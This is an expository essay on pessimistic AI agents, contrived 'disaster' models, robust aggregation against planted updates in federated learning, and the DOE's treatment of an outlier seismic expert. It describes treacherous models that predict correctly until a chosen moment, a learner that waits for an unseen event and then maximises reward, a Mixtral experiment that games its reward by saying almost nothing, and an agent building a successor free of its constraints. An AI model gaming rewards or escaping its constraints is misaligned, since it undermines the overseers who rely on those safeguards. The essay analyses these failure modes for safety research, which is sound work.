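The agent is also far too computationally demanding to build, because it would have to weigh an enormous number of models and find the worst case for every possible plan. Cohen and Hutter say their algorithm is practical only with a very simple class of models. They hope tractable approximations will preserve the results, but they don't show that any do.

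Cohen returned to this drawback in a later post. *safety cases for pessimism* describes a version in which a trained adversary searches for a model that fits the data nearly as well as the best one but predicts low rewards, and the agent learns to act inside that model. In the post's example of a silly disaster model, God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. Cohen suggests penalising complexity enough that the adversary can't choose this model. That may work for the ferries, but it doesn't help with the heater, because the program that predicts disaster at setting 9 is equally short whether or not setting 9 is harmless.

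The post's other suggestion is to be pessimistic only about chosen questions, such as whether the agent is lying, for which designers can supply labelled examples. This seems a much more promising way to avoid paralysis. The drawback is that someone has to name the danger in advance, and the original theorem was attractive because it didn't require this.

### The mentor as a way out

The theorem restricts only what the agent does by itself, so the mentor can still turn the dial to 9. If the reward is then 0.9, that outcome had probability zero under the disaster model for that setting, so the model's weight drops to zero. Other disaster models survive, such as one that predicts ruin the second time the dial reaches 9, or one that predicts it the first time the dial reaches 9 on a hot day. But these take longer to describe, so they tend to start with less weight, and further demonstrations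 rule out more of them.

The agent decides partly at random when to defer to the mentor. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor, each with a probability equal to its posterior weight, and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world. It defers if this exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random positive amount. Suppose it draws a mentor who would use setting 9 and a world in which that setting earns 0.9, which is 0.3 more than the agent's worst-case reward. If the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, as in one of the paper's examples, the agent defers with 15 percent probability.

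Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and that its probability of deferring to the mentor approaches zero. Roughly, each model either comes to predict correctly the results of what the agent keeps doing or loses its weight. The agent's worst-case estimate for familiar behaviour therefore approaches the true value, but its estimate for untried behaviour can stay at 0.

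This is a good answer to the objection that contrived models must paralyse a cautious agent, but it has limits. The result holds only eventually, and the paper gives no bound on how long that takes. Doing as well as the mentor might also be a modest achievement. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent can do better than the mentor in a toy case where the mentor flips a coin between an action that earns 1 and an action that earns 1/2. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time, which doesn't require any action the mentor hasn't already taken.

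They argue informally that, in realistic cases, a 99 percent pessimistic agent should be able to exploit any pattern it is 99 percent sure of, and that humans probably miss many such patterns. That is plausible, but the agent in the example above needed $\beta = 0.999999$, and humans presumably miss far fewer patterns that their own observations make that certain.

The agent's safety also depends on the mentor acting safely. If the mentor turns the dial to 9 and the tank bursts, the theorem still holds. The mentor must be someone who wouldn't take an action that leads to disaster, but doesn't have to recognise every such action, which would be difficult.

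### Replacing the cut-off with an imaginary loss

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a later design that keeps the contrived models but removes the cut-off that decides which of them count. Its agent takes a weighted average over all its models. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models allow for a reward as low as $-L$, a large loss that never occurs. Once the agent is used to rewards near 1, it has little to gain from trying anything new and, according to its models, a lot to lose.

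If the agent gives probability $q$ to receiving $-L$ forever, its expected reward is at most

$$(1-q)\times 1 - Lq = 1-(L+1)q.$$

With $L = 1{,}000$ this is $1-1001q$, the same expression as in the ten-model example. The agent hands control to a mentor when its expected reward falls to $-1$ or below, which must happen once $q$ reaches 2/1,001, or about 0.2 percent. A contrived model now affects the decision in proportion to its weight, and designers set the weight needed to trigger a handover by choosing $L$.

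Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent won't be the first to cause an event if

$$L \ge 2^{K+C},$$

where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that detects the event and $C$ is a constant. They describe the 2020 safety bound as looser because it also depends on how complex the true environment is. The new condition has no such dependence, and when it holds, the protection is certain rather than probable. For an event that takes 20 bits to detect, though, $L$ has to be at least about a million times $2^C$, and the paper doesn't give a value for $C$. A larger $L$ also means that the agent needs more demonstrations of an event before it will cause the event itself.

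The paper also limits how often the agent defers for safety. The expected number of such steps is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w},$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is the value of a reward one step from now relative to the same reward today. With $L$ at one million, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $w = 0.1$, the limit is about 230 million steps. The agent may need far fewer, but each extra bit in the event's description doubles both the $L$ that safety requires and this limit.

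The agent also hands control to a mentor at random times, less and less often, so that it can learn. Under the schedule that Ebtekar and Cohen analyse, with the same discount factor, mentors would still choose about 70 percent of the actions around the millionth step and about a quarter around the billionth. The agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all steps, and this paper, unlike the 2020 one, proves a rate at which that happens.

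Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent still can't tell good new events from bad ones. If reaching some level of performance would be a new event that no mentor can bring about, the agent can't reach it either. The agent might also build a successor that lacks the original's constraints, and a mentor who took over the original might be unable to stop the successor. The agent is not computable, and the paper reports no experiments.

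### When the same construction makes an agent less safe

Models that match past observations and then predict something different can also permit a catastrophe. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies a common way of restraining a reinforcement learner. Developers train a model to predict what a trusted human would do, then penalise the learner for straying too far from those predictions. The penalty is small for any action that the model gives a reasonable probability.

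Suppose the predictor is Bayesian and averages over many models of the human. For each model, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new event $E$, then predicts that the human will do whatever maximises reward. As with the disaster model, no data collected before $E$ can lower its weight relative to the original. The learner can wait for $E$ and then maximise reward, with a penalty that depends mainly on how simple $E$ and the reward are. More training data barely helps, even if the human would never behave that way. A contrived model with little weight can therefore matter a great deal when an agent is looking for behaviour that the model allows.

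Cohen and colleagues had a language model, Mixtral, play a teacher and rewarded it when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The tighter of two limits on straying from the original model roughly allowed behaviour that the original would show in one conversation in 22,000. The teacher used most of this allowance to switch to saying almost nothing, which tended to produce empty replies. When the researchers used GPT-3.5 to compare the two teachers, it rated the original better in about 85 percent of comparisons. The experiment shows that a trained agent can adopt a simple behaviour that its predictor hadn't ruled out. It doesn't show the full failure, which Cohen and colleagues say was beyond the systems available when they wrote.

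Their remedy, which exists only in theory, uses the models of the human that have the most weight. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and the agent asks for help when they disagree. If the true model of the human is among them and gives an action probability zero, the agent can't take that action. This protection comes from a true model, whereas the 2020 agent relied on a false one.

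A practical version might replace the full set of models with a small ensemble of trained ones. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant groups of well-supported models. If training never produces the model that would have ruled out an action, the developers have in effect dropped that model without seeing what it predicted.

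## Planted models in machine learning

A planted model is one that someone puts in the agent's set to steer the decision. The false models in Cohen and Hutter's design benefit nobody and are in the set only because the designers let in every simple program. Computer scientists have studied the problem of planted models closely in distributed learning, where many participants train one machine-learning system together. Hospitals, for example, can use it to learn from one another's patients without sharing records. Each hospital sends a central server an update, a list of numbers showing how the system should change to fit that hospital's data. The server combines the updates, adjusts the system and starts another round. It never sees the records, so it can't check whether a hospital has sent a false update.

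Choosing whether the server should keep an outlying update is like choosing whether to keep one expert estimate that is far from the other nine, though an update isn't a prediction of disaster. Most standard defences are forms of trimming.

### Limiting what one participant can do

The simplest server averages the updates. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that a single bad participant who knows the other updates can then produce any result. For example, nine honest hospitals might send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2 for one of the numbers in the update. Their average is 1. A tenth participant can bring the average of all ten to −5 by sending −59.

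The coordinate-wise median avoids this by taking the middle value for each number separately, which here is 1.0. The trimmed mean drops a fixed count of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Dropping one from each end removes −59 and 1.2 and gives 0.975. Whatever the tenth participant sends, the trimmed mean stays between 0.975 and 1.025. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) proved error rates for both methods and showed that the trimmed mean's rate is about as good as any rule could achieve.

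Blanchard and colleagues proposed a third rule, Krum, which compares whole updates. If the server expects at most $f$ bad participants out of $n$, it adds up the squared distances from each update to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, then uses only the update with the lowest total. In the example, with $f=1$, each update has seven neighbours. The total is 0.08 for an update of 1.0 and more than 25,000 for −59, so the server uses 1.0. If the totals included distant updates, colluding participants could send some extreme updates to shift the centre and place another one there. Krum's guarantee requires $n > 2f+2$.

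The proof for Krum also assumes that all honest participants draw their data at random from the same source. Under that assumption, an honest update is far from the others only by chance, so distance is evidence of a fault and trimming works much like screening. Blanchard and colleagues count biases in how data are distributed as a possible cause of failure, so by their definition an honest hospital with unusual patients is a fault to guard against.

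### Two worlds with the same messages

Patients differ between hospitals. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, pointed out that the server can't tell whether a strange update comes from an attacker or from an honest participant with valuable, specialised data.

Suppose nine participants send 0 and the tenth sends 10. If the tenth is an attacker who made the number up, the right answer is 0, the average of the nine honest updates. If the tenth is an honest hospital that treats patients the others never see, the right answer is 1, the average of all ten. The messages are identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only the messages gives the same output $z$. Since the two right answers are 1 apart, $z$ is off by at least 1/2 in at least one of the cases. The median outputs 0, which is right only if the 10 was planted, and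 the average outputs 1, which is right only if the 10 was honest.

The server could choose a sensible compromise if it were given the rate at which such messages are planted, but that rate would have to come from something other than the messages.

The same argument shows how the unavoidable error grows. Let a fraction $\delta$ of the participants send $x$ while the rest send 0. If everyone is honest, the right answer is $\delta x$. The participants' average squared distance from it, which measures how varied their data are, is $\zeta^2 = \delta(1-\delta)x^2$. If the dissenters are attackers, the right answer is 0. So in one of the two worlds the squared error is at least

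$$\left(\frac{\delta x}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\delta\zeta^2}{4(1-\delta)} \ge \frac{\delta\zeta^2}{4}.$$

In the example, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\zeta^2 = 9$, which gives the squared error of 1/4 found above.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove a lower bound of this form for every learning algorithm. Some set of participants makes the algorithm's squared error at least a constant times $\delta\zeta^2$, however long training lasts. They also give a method whose error matches the bound up to a constant factor. The error is zero only if there are no attackers or the honest participants' data don't vary.

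Each way around the bound needs an extra assumption. Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, give the server its own trustworthy dataset, and their method then needs only one honest participant. Karimireddy and colleagues show that the problem also goes away if the system is large enough to fit every honest participant's data at once, because the honest updates then converge during training and an attacker's stand out. This works only when further training can settle the disagreement, which it can't do for an event that nobody has seen.

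The bound probably understates how much harm the error can do when the lone source is warning of a catastrophe. In distributed learning, the tenth hospital's patients count for a tenth of the total, so ignoring them does limited damage to the average. But if one engineer's warning about a bridge is correct, everyone on it is at risk, including people who trusted the other nine engineers.

### What honest participants lose

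Robust rules can reduce accuracy even when no one attacks. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a system to recognise handwritten digits with 20 honest participants, using data in which some digits were much rarer than others. When every participant had the same mix of data, all the rules reached about 98 percent accuracy. When the data differed between participants, averaging reached 98.75 percent, but Krum fell to 89.90 and the median to 80.36. The systems trained with the robust rules had learned only the two or three most common digits.

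In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) tested eight rules on real medical data, divided among the four to six hospitals or regions that supplied it. The table shows results with no attackers and every participant weighted equally. The skin-image scores weight every type of lesion equally, however rare.

| Rule | Digits, varied data (Karimireddy and colleagues) | Skin images (Malkani) | Heart disease (Malkani) |
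|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.75% | 49.6% | 70.9% |
| Median | 80.36% | 44.3% | 72.8% |
| Krum | 89.90% | 23.2% | needs more hospitals |
| Centred clipping | 98.78% | 49.4% | 73.4% |

Centred clipping shortens updates that are too far from a reference point instead of dropping them, so an outlier keeps some influence. It performed almost as well as averaging on the digits and skin images, and better on heart disease. The median also helped with heart disease, so trimming doesn't always hurt honest participants. Clipping was a weaker defence in Malkani's third dataset, on breast cancer. When the largest region attacked, clipping lost 8.7 points and the median lost 3.6.

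The robust rules reduced the influence of participants whose updates were atypical, even when those participants held most of the data. In the heart data, a Swiss hospital with only 30 training patients sent the most unusual updates, and the rules cut its influence to between 0.49 and 0.66 of an equal share. In the skin data, the unusual updates came from the largest centre, which held 53.4 percent of the images, and the median cut its influence to 0.48 of an equal share. Under a related rule, accuracy on the smallest centre's own patients rose from 76.6 to 91.3 percent.

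Weighting each hospital by its number of patients did not fix the median, because the largest skin centre held more than half the weight and so controlled the result completely. Even with no attacker, accuracy at the second-largest centre was 43.1 percent, compared with 74.3 percent under a weighted average. When the largest centre attacked, the weighted median took its values, and the resulting system did little better than guessing.

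Malkani also measured the effect of losing a hospital's data altogether. When the largest skin centre attacked, the unweighted robust rules lost 2.3 to 3.8 points to the attack and another 7.5 to 10.4 because that centre's honest data were gone. Leaving out a hospital could also lower accuracy for its own patients, by 34.4 points in the worst heart-disease case, which involved a Hungarian hospital. These experiments used simple linear models and very few hospitals, so the sizes of the losses may not carry over to larger systems.

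Planted updates also don't have to be outliers. In one of Malkani's tests on the heart data, the attacker kept its update within the normal spread of the honest ones. Accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital fell by 9.5 points under the median but hardly changed under plain averaging. *Fairis* (2026) describes attacks that distance-based rules aren't designed to detect, which make a system unfair while leaving its overall accuracy near normal. So trimming can drop an honest outlier and keep a planted model that resembles the majority.

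### Planted alarms and planted reassurance

The two-worlds argument applies to vetoes. Suppose ten hospitals each supply a model of a new drug's effects, and the status quo is the old drug. Nine models predict a benefit and the tenth predicts deaths. The tenth may come from a hospital that treats patients with a condition the others rarely see, or from a rival manufacturer that wants to keep the new drug off the market.

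Under the unanimity rule, the rival needs only one of the ten models to block the drug. But the drug's maker can't force approval by planting reassuring models, even if it controls nine of the ten, because the honest hospital's model can still veto the drug.

Trimming has the opposite weakness. It discards a lone alarm whether it comes from the rival or the honest hospital, so the maker doesn't need to plant anything to suppress it. If several hospitals raise the alarm, the maker can plant reassuring models to turn the hospitals' models into outliers. For example, if three out of five honest models predict deaths, the median model does too. After the maker adds two reassuring models, only three out of seven predict deaths, and the median model predicts none.

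In the ten-model example, a missed disaster is a thousand times as bad as a wrongly blocked action, which favours the veto for a single decision. But attackers can respond to this rule by planting false alarms. If one decision in 10,000 conceals a disaster and an attacker plants a lone alarm in each of the others, only one lone alarm in 10,000 is correct, well below the example's threshold of 1 in 1,001. An attacker who plants enough alarms can therefore make it reasonable to ignore the genuine ones too, unless the agent can tell them apart in another way, such as by checking where each model came from. Attackers can also submit many copies of one model, which distorts any rule that counts models.

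### Models that predict well until a chosen moment

A very broad set of models may contain hostile ones even if no one has tampered with it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that this is true of the universal prior, a theoretical starting point for prediction. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains that this prior covers every program that outputs a string of symbols and gives shorter programs more weight.

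1. Some short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws, and intelligent beings could evolve in some of them.
2. Those beings might work out that people elsewhere use the universal prior to make important decisions.
3. They could arrange for an easily located part of their universe to contain a record that matches everything such a predictor has seen, followed by a false prediction at a moment they choose.
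4. A program that simulates their universe and reads out this record fits all past data. If it is short enough, the predictor will give it a lot of weight and follow it at that moment.

The hostile program might even be shorter than the correct one, which has to specify where in the universe the predictor's data come from. The hostile program may not need to specify this separately, since the beings' interest in important decisions may already pick out that place.

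This argument is speculative, and some people who know it well aren't convinced. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* says the argument never made sense to its author. Wyeth used to object that if a predictor that reasons properly takes such simulations seriously, people should too, so there is no attack. He has since partly changed his mind (*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, 2025). The general problem doesn't depend on simulated beings, though. Any model that matches the truth until a chosen moment keeps its relative weight until then, as the disaster model does.

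Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a learner that offers a defence. It imitates a demonstrator, such as a human, and keeps a set of models of what the demonstrator would do. To stay in the set, a model must pass the same weight test, with the same $\alpha$, that Bengio and colleagues later used for their guardrail. The learner gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it, a cautious rule that Cohen and colleagues later proposed for restraining reinforcement learners. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

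If one model gives "brake" a probability of 0.7 and "continue" 0.3, while another gives 0.4 and 0.6, the learner brakes with probability 0.4, continues with probability 0.3 and asks for help with probability 0.3. Now suppose a hostile model has matched the correct one for a thousand steps, then gives a probability of 1 to the human releasing a dangerous chemical. The correct model gives this a probability of 0. The lowest probability for each action is therefore 0, so the learner asks the human, who doesn't release the chemical. The hostile model gave that choice a probability of 0, so it loses all its weight. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen's 2021 post about the paper, presents asking for help when plausible models disagree as a way to limit what hostile models could accomplish.

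As with the guardrail, the correct model very probably stays in the set if $\alpha$ is well below its prior $w$. While it does, no action is more than twice as likely at a given step as it would be if the demonstrator were acting alone, because the learner chooses the action with at most the demonstrator's probability, and when the learner asks, the demonstrator chooses it with the usual probability. Small excesses can still add up over a long run, so Cohen and colleagues also prove that events that are extremely unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely over a whole run, though their bound shrinks slowly.

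The learner also asks less and less often, but the guarantee on this is weak. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of available actions, then

$$E\left[\sum_t \theta_t^3\right] \le \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

With two actions, $w = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, the right-hand side is almost five trillion. The learner did far better in a toy simulation of a travel agent who recommends restaurants, though none of the simulation's roughly half a million models was hostile. Over 20 runs, the learner asked about 487 times on average, out of some 12,000 occasions when a client needed a recommendation, and no client quit.

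A commenter on Cohen's post described a much harder case. There are $N$ equally weighted models, and only one is correct. At most decisions, a single bad model differs from the rest, a different one each time. At one decision, all the bad models output the same catastrophic action and only the correct model differs. The learner can't tell which decision this is, so it has to ask the demonstrator all $N$ times. This resembles the two-worlds problem, with a demonstrator available to settle it. A learner that trimmed the outlier each time would ask no questions and would take the catastrophic action once.

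Since the correct model has a prior of $1/N$ here, the number of questions grows in proportion to $1/w$, and the commenter thought $w$ could be astronomically small. Cohen replied that the case was unrealistic because most wrong models make mistakes early and soon lose their weight. After that, he argued, the important quantity is the treacherous models' weight relative to the correct model's. Another commenter sketched a rule for simplified cases in which the number of questions depends mainly on this ratio. If the ratio is small, the defence needs few questions. But the first commenter put significant probability on the ratio being $2^{100}$ or more, and nobody in the discussion had a way to measure it.

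### Why an untested disaster model survives

Asking the demonstrator what to do helps discredit a model that is wrong about the demonstrator, because each answer is evidence of how the demonstrator acts. It helps much less with a model that is wrong about the world, such as the one that predicts disaster at setting 9 in the chemical plant. If the agent asks the operator a million times and the operator always leaves the dial at 6, the answers don't lower that model's weight relative to the true model's. The agent can't test the model by turning the dial to 9 either, because the model's veto prevents it.

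A hostile model that predicts correctly until a chosen moment has to make a false prediction then to have any effect, whereas a disaster model has its effect without being tested. So a record of correct predictions, however long, doesn't show that an alarm about an untried action is genuine, and asking whenever models disagree could go on indefinitely without settling the question.

The imitation learner avoids the problem because it doesn't need models of the world. If the operator would turn the dial to 9, the learner eventually will too, whatever a contrived model of the tank predicts. Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend imitation more broadly in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, rejecting six arguments that it could lead to human extinction, including Christiano's. But the learner relies on the operator's judgement about untried actions. If someone has persuaded the operator,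 with no good evidence, that setting 9 will burst the tank, the learner will copy the operator's caution and leave the dial at 6.

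## The fifth ground-motion expert in American seismic hazard studies

Unlike the server that combines hospitals' updates, people who combine the judgements of human experts can usually find out how each expert reached them. Around 1990 the US Department of Energy (DOE) had to decide what to do about one earthquake expert whose model gave strong shaking a much higher probability than his colleagues' models did, and it was able to examine how he had built the model.

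### Similar medians, different means

A probabilistic seismic hazard analysis estimates the annual probability that shaking at a site will exceed a given level. Analysts need to know where earthquakes start, how often they occur and how quickly shaking weakens with distance (attenuation). Large earthquakes are rare in the eastern United States, so specialists have little evidence from the region and interpret it very differently.

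*Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) describes how two groups made such estimates for eastern nuclear plants in the late 1980s. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) covered 69 sites for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It questioned many experts individually, some about where and how often earthquakes occur and others about ground motion. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) covered most of the same sites, but it put its earth scientists into teams and had its own analysts choose and weight the ground-motion models.

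*An Interim Recommendation for DOE Use of the LLNL and EPRI Hazard* (Cornell, 1991) compared the LLNL and EPRI results at about 70 sites. The two studies had similar medians but widely different estimates of uncertainty, so their means were very different. This was awkward for DOE, which stated its design targets as mean probabilities.

Cornell explained that estimates of rare events often span a factor of a hundred or more. They may be symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, but the mean is calculated from the ordinary numbers, so the highest estimates dominate it. Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of damaging shaking at 1, 2, 3 and 4 in 100,000. The table shows how adding a fifth expert's estimate changes the result.

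| Fifth expert's estimate (in 100,000) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| No fifth expert | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 100 | 22.0 | 3 |

A fifth estimate of 100 raises the mean almost ninefold and the median by a fifth. An estimate of 0.01 is proportionally even further from the others, but it lowers the mean by only a fifth, and no low estimate could lower it much more.

That doesn't make the median the better measure, because it would still be 3 if the fifth expert had put the chance at one in ten. Much like trimming, it doesn't reflect how bad a warning is. The mean of 22 is right for anyone who gives the fifth expert a credence of 1/5, as equal weighting does. With a credence of 1 percent, the weighted mean would be about 3.5. So the disagreement is about how much weight the fifth expert deserves.

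### What the fifth expert assumed

DOE's documents call this expert "LLNL attenuation expert 5", or AE5. The East had few instrument readings of strong shaking, but it had historical damage reports, which seismologists grade on an intensity scale. AE5's model combined how intensity falls with distance in eastern North America and how intensity relates to ground motion in California.

DOE set out the objections to this model in short titled sections of its standard DOE-STD-1024-92, approved in December 1992. According to DOE's *Jack Benjamin and Associates Summary Issues* (1992), the consultancy Risk Engineering argued that the Californian relationship might not hold in the East, where ground motion differs in frequency, duration and wave type. It also thought that substituting one relationship into the other biased the results. It compared the models with records of the 1988 Saguenay earthquake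 in Quebec and found AE5's generally inconsistent with them, though none of the models fitted the records over the whole range of 40 to 200 kilometres.

A second consultancy, Jack Benjamin and Associates, compared the models with a set of eastern records. DOE's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Draft New Production Reactor Probabilistic Seismic Hazard* (1992) reports that AE5's model fitted particularly badly at low frequencies. This is only indirect evidence about peak acceleration, the measure DOE used, because peak acceleration depends more on high frequencies.

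AE5 had a large effect on LLNL's results. DOE's *Outline of Steps to Develop Pseudo-Mean Correction Factor* (1992) compares the 85th percentile of the estimated hazard with the median, for shaking above 0.2g (a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity). At a typical reactor site the ratio was 11.17 with AE5 and 7.18 without him, and EPRI's was 3.34. If the estimates follow a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, Cornell's method converts such a ratio $r$ into

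$$\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{median}} = e^{(\ln r)^2/2}.$$

By this formula, LLNL's mean was about 18 times its median with AE5 included and about 7 times without him, while EPRI's mean was about twice its median.

LLNL's medians also fell without AE5. In DOE's *Summary of LLNL/EPRI Ratio for Peak Ground Acceleration* (1992), LLNL's median hazard is typically 1.67 times EPRI's with AE5 and 1.06 times without him. The median barely moved in the table above because the middle estimates were close together, but LLNL's were more spread out. If AE5's curves made up the top fifth of the total, removing them would have put the new median at the old 40th percentile, which is much lower in such a wide distribution. Together, the changes in the median and the ratio suggest, very roughly, that leaving out AE5 cut LLNL's mean at a typical site to about a quarter of what it was with him.

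He probably mattered less at DOE's Savannah River Site in South Carolina, because his model had most influence at sites on rock and Savannah River is on deep soil. Still, of the 2,750 curves LLNL calculated there, the highest 21 supplied about half the mean, and the single highest supplied 13 percent. That curve implied a 1 in 7.6 chance every year of shaking above 0.25g. If that were true, the chance of a century without such shaking would be less than one in a million.

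Jack Benjamin and Associates thought some of the highest curves might come from an error in converting estimates of how often earthquakes occur from intensity to magnitude. Some of those estimates were very strange even before conversion. DOE's *Risk Engineering, Inc. Summary Issues* (1992) mentions an expert whose range for the source near Charleston ran from an earthquake above magnitude 5 every 20 days to one every 2,290 years. Jack Benjamin and Associates attributed most of the difference between the studies to the experts' assumptions about how often earthquakes occur and how large they can get, rather than to AE5.

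### What DOE decided

DOE's seismic working group met the investigators in March 1991. It concluded that nobody should use the mean curve from either study directly, and that the estimates above the 85th percentile were too doubtful to dominate the choice of design (DOE's *Seismic Working Group Meeting of March 11, 1991* (1992)). The group also had doubts about EPRI, which used only three attenuation models and might have understated the uncertainty.

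The standard let sites keep their older hazard values or use a new procedure. Under the new procedure, engineers read the peak acceleration at their design probability from each study's median curve, leaving AE5 out of LLNL's. They took the geometric mean of the two accelerations and multiplied it by 1.80, or by 1.65 for the rarest events, to allow for uncertainty. For example, if the two medians gave 0.10g and 0.08g, multiplying by 1.80 would give a design value of about 0.16g.

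An early DOE draft left out AE5, the fifth expert. A later draft deliberately included him, on the grounds that a conservative bias would make engineering assessments more stable until someone resolved the dispute. Critics of trimming make a similar argument. In DOE's *Part A Comments* (1992), a reviewer objected that including AE5 raised the design acceleration by 25 to 40 percent. The reviewer wrote that engineers already add a little caution at each step of an evaluation, and that together these margins could double or triple the final demands on a building, or worse. The reviewer preferred to start with unbiased inputs and then test whether the conclusions were sensitive to them.

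The final version left AE5 out again. DOE's *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992) justified this partly by noting that the calculation without AE5 better matched preliminary new results from LLNL. It also noted that AE5 had since changed his model.

Leaving AE5 out was mostly screening, because the main objections concerned how he had derived his model and how well it fitted the data. Risk Engineering compared the other experts' models with the same earthquake. It was also willing to reject estimates for being too low, and recommended excluding one EPRI team, Dames and Moore, from the Savannah River calculation because the team's inputs didn't fully account for past earthquakes nearby. DOE's procedure, however, excluded only AE5.

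The reasoning also involved some trimming. The reviewer argued that the results with AE5 "are outliers, and should not be used", which is an objection to how far they lay from the other results. The working group's distrust of everything above the 85th percentile was even closer to trimming, though it had reasons to think those curves unrealistic. DOE's factors of 1.80 and 1.65 did restore an upper tail, but one of standard shape, extrapolated from the less extreme estimates. That tail protects against ordinary uncertainty, but it wouldn't capture a danger that only the most extreme curves reflected.

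### What the lower estimates show

In LLNL's new preliminary results, the mean probability of shaking above about 0.2g at Savannah River was roughly an eighth of the old figure. Several things had changed at once, so the drop does not prove that AE5 had been wrong. The experts on earthquake frequency had mostly narrowed their ranges, and the attenuation experts had reconsidered how much ground motion varies at random. DOE judged the change in AE5's own model relatively minor at this site. In LLNL's trials, narrowing the range of attenuation uncertainty cut the mean by 30 to 50 percent. If the effects multiply, the other changes must account for a further factor of about four to six, and most of that presumably came from the estimates of earthquake frequency.

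AE5's change of mind is better evidence against his original model than the lower mean is. If the person who proposed a model no longer stands by it, that is a good reason to give it less weight, whatever it predicts. It isn't conclusive, since experts sometimes yield to pressure. The lower mean came from people reconsidering their judgements, and they had no new run of eastern earthquakes to test them against.

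Estimates later rose again. WSRC's *SRS Bedrock PSHA Design Basis Justification* (2005) reported that newer hazard estimates for hard rock at Savannah River exceeded the design levels based on LLNL's 1993 and EPRI's 1988 studies, mainly because of a higher rate of earthquakes near Charleston and a better treatment of uncertainty in the attenuation models. At 29 eastern nuclear sites, the median yearly probability of shaking stronger than the plant was designed for had been 1 in 100,000. According to NRC's *Issue 199*, preliminary work from 2004 suggested that it had risen to about 6 or 7 in 100,000, mainly because of new ground-motion modelling.

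So at least some mainstream estimates from the early 1990s were probably too low, partly because they underestimated ground motion, AE5's field. This suggests that DOE was right to add a margin for uncertainty after it dropped his model. It doesn't vindicate him, because specialists raised their estimates in response to newer models, and a higher consensus doesn't show that the Californian relationship holds in the East.

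### How much weight an outlier should get

DOE, the NRC and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) in 1993, after several attempts to explain the gap between the two studies had failed. Budnitz chaired it, and Cornell was one of its seven members. The committee concluded that differences in procedure, such as how analysts questioned experts and combined their answers, mattered more than differences in geology.

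Its guidance defines an outlier expert as one whose interpretation is far from those of the rest of the panel and who, in the opinion of the other members and the person running the study, cannot support it with solid data or reasoning. An expert with an extreme view and a good argument is therefore not an outlier. The definition is much closer to screening than to trimming, although people ask for the argument because the view is extreme.

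Budnitz and colleagues describe an expert in an earlier study who was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the scale, would occur throughout the north-western United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting gives this expert a fifth of the total. The person running the study might want to reduce that weight, but doing so seems to put one scientist's judgement above another's. Their committee answered that a panel should represent all informed specialists in the field, not only its own members. If the expert agrees that perhaps one specialist in a hundred would share the view, a weight of 1/100 is appropriate.

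The same point holds for a panel of any size. Suppose one member of a panel of $n$ holds a view that nobody else in the field shares, while each of the others has one like-minded colleague outside the panel. The field then has $2n-1$ members, so the lone view should get a weight of $1/(2n-1)$ instead of $1/n$. For a panel of five, that is 1/9. In the earlier example with a fifth estimate of 100, that weight would lower the mean from 22 to about 13.

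The committee still preferred equal weights when the experts were equally credible, had studied the same data and models, and together were a fair sample of the field. Under the guidance, the experts therefore question one another at length before anyone combines their answers. At the committee's own workshops, this showed that many disagreements were misunderstandings. The guidance also recommends agreeing in advance on grounds for removing someone from a panel. Its example, from a study of Yucca Mountain in Nevada, lists failings such as refusing to consider other models or not doing the work, but doesn't include giving an extreme estimate.

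This is a sensible compromise between a veto and exclusion, because the lone model stays in the calculation and can still raise the mean. But the weight measures how representative a view is, and the committee deliberately avoided asking whether it was correct. A correct expert whom 99 colleagues reject would get a weight of 1 percent. That may be a fair credence if the 99 reached their views independently, but it could be far too low if they all relied on the same mistaken assumption. Analysts could look for other grounds for weighting experts, such as their scores on questions with known answers.

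The guidance also treats high and low estimates differently. It advises against spending time on down-weighting an unusually low estimate, since this would hardly change the mean. In the five-expert example, removing the expert who said 1 in 100,000 would indeed make little difference, but if closer questioning led that expert to say 1 in 100 instead, the mean would rise enormously. A committee that questions only the experts with high estimates will correct overestimates of the hazard but not underestimates.

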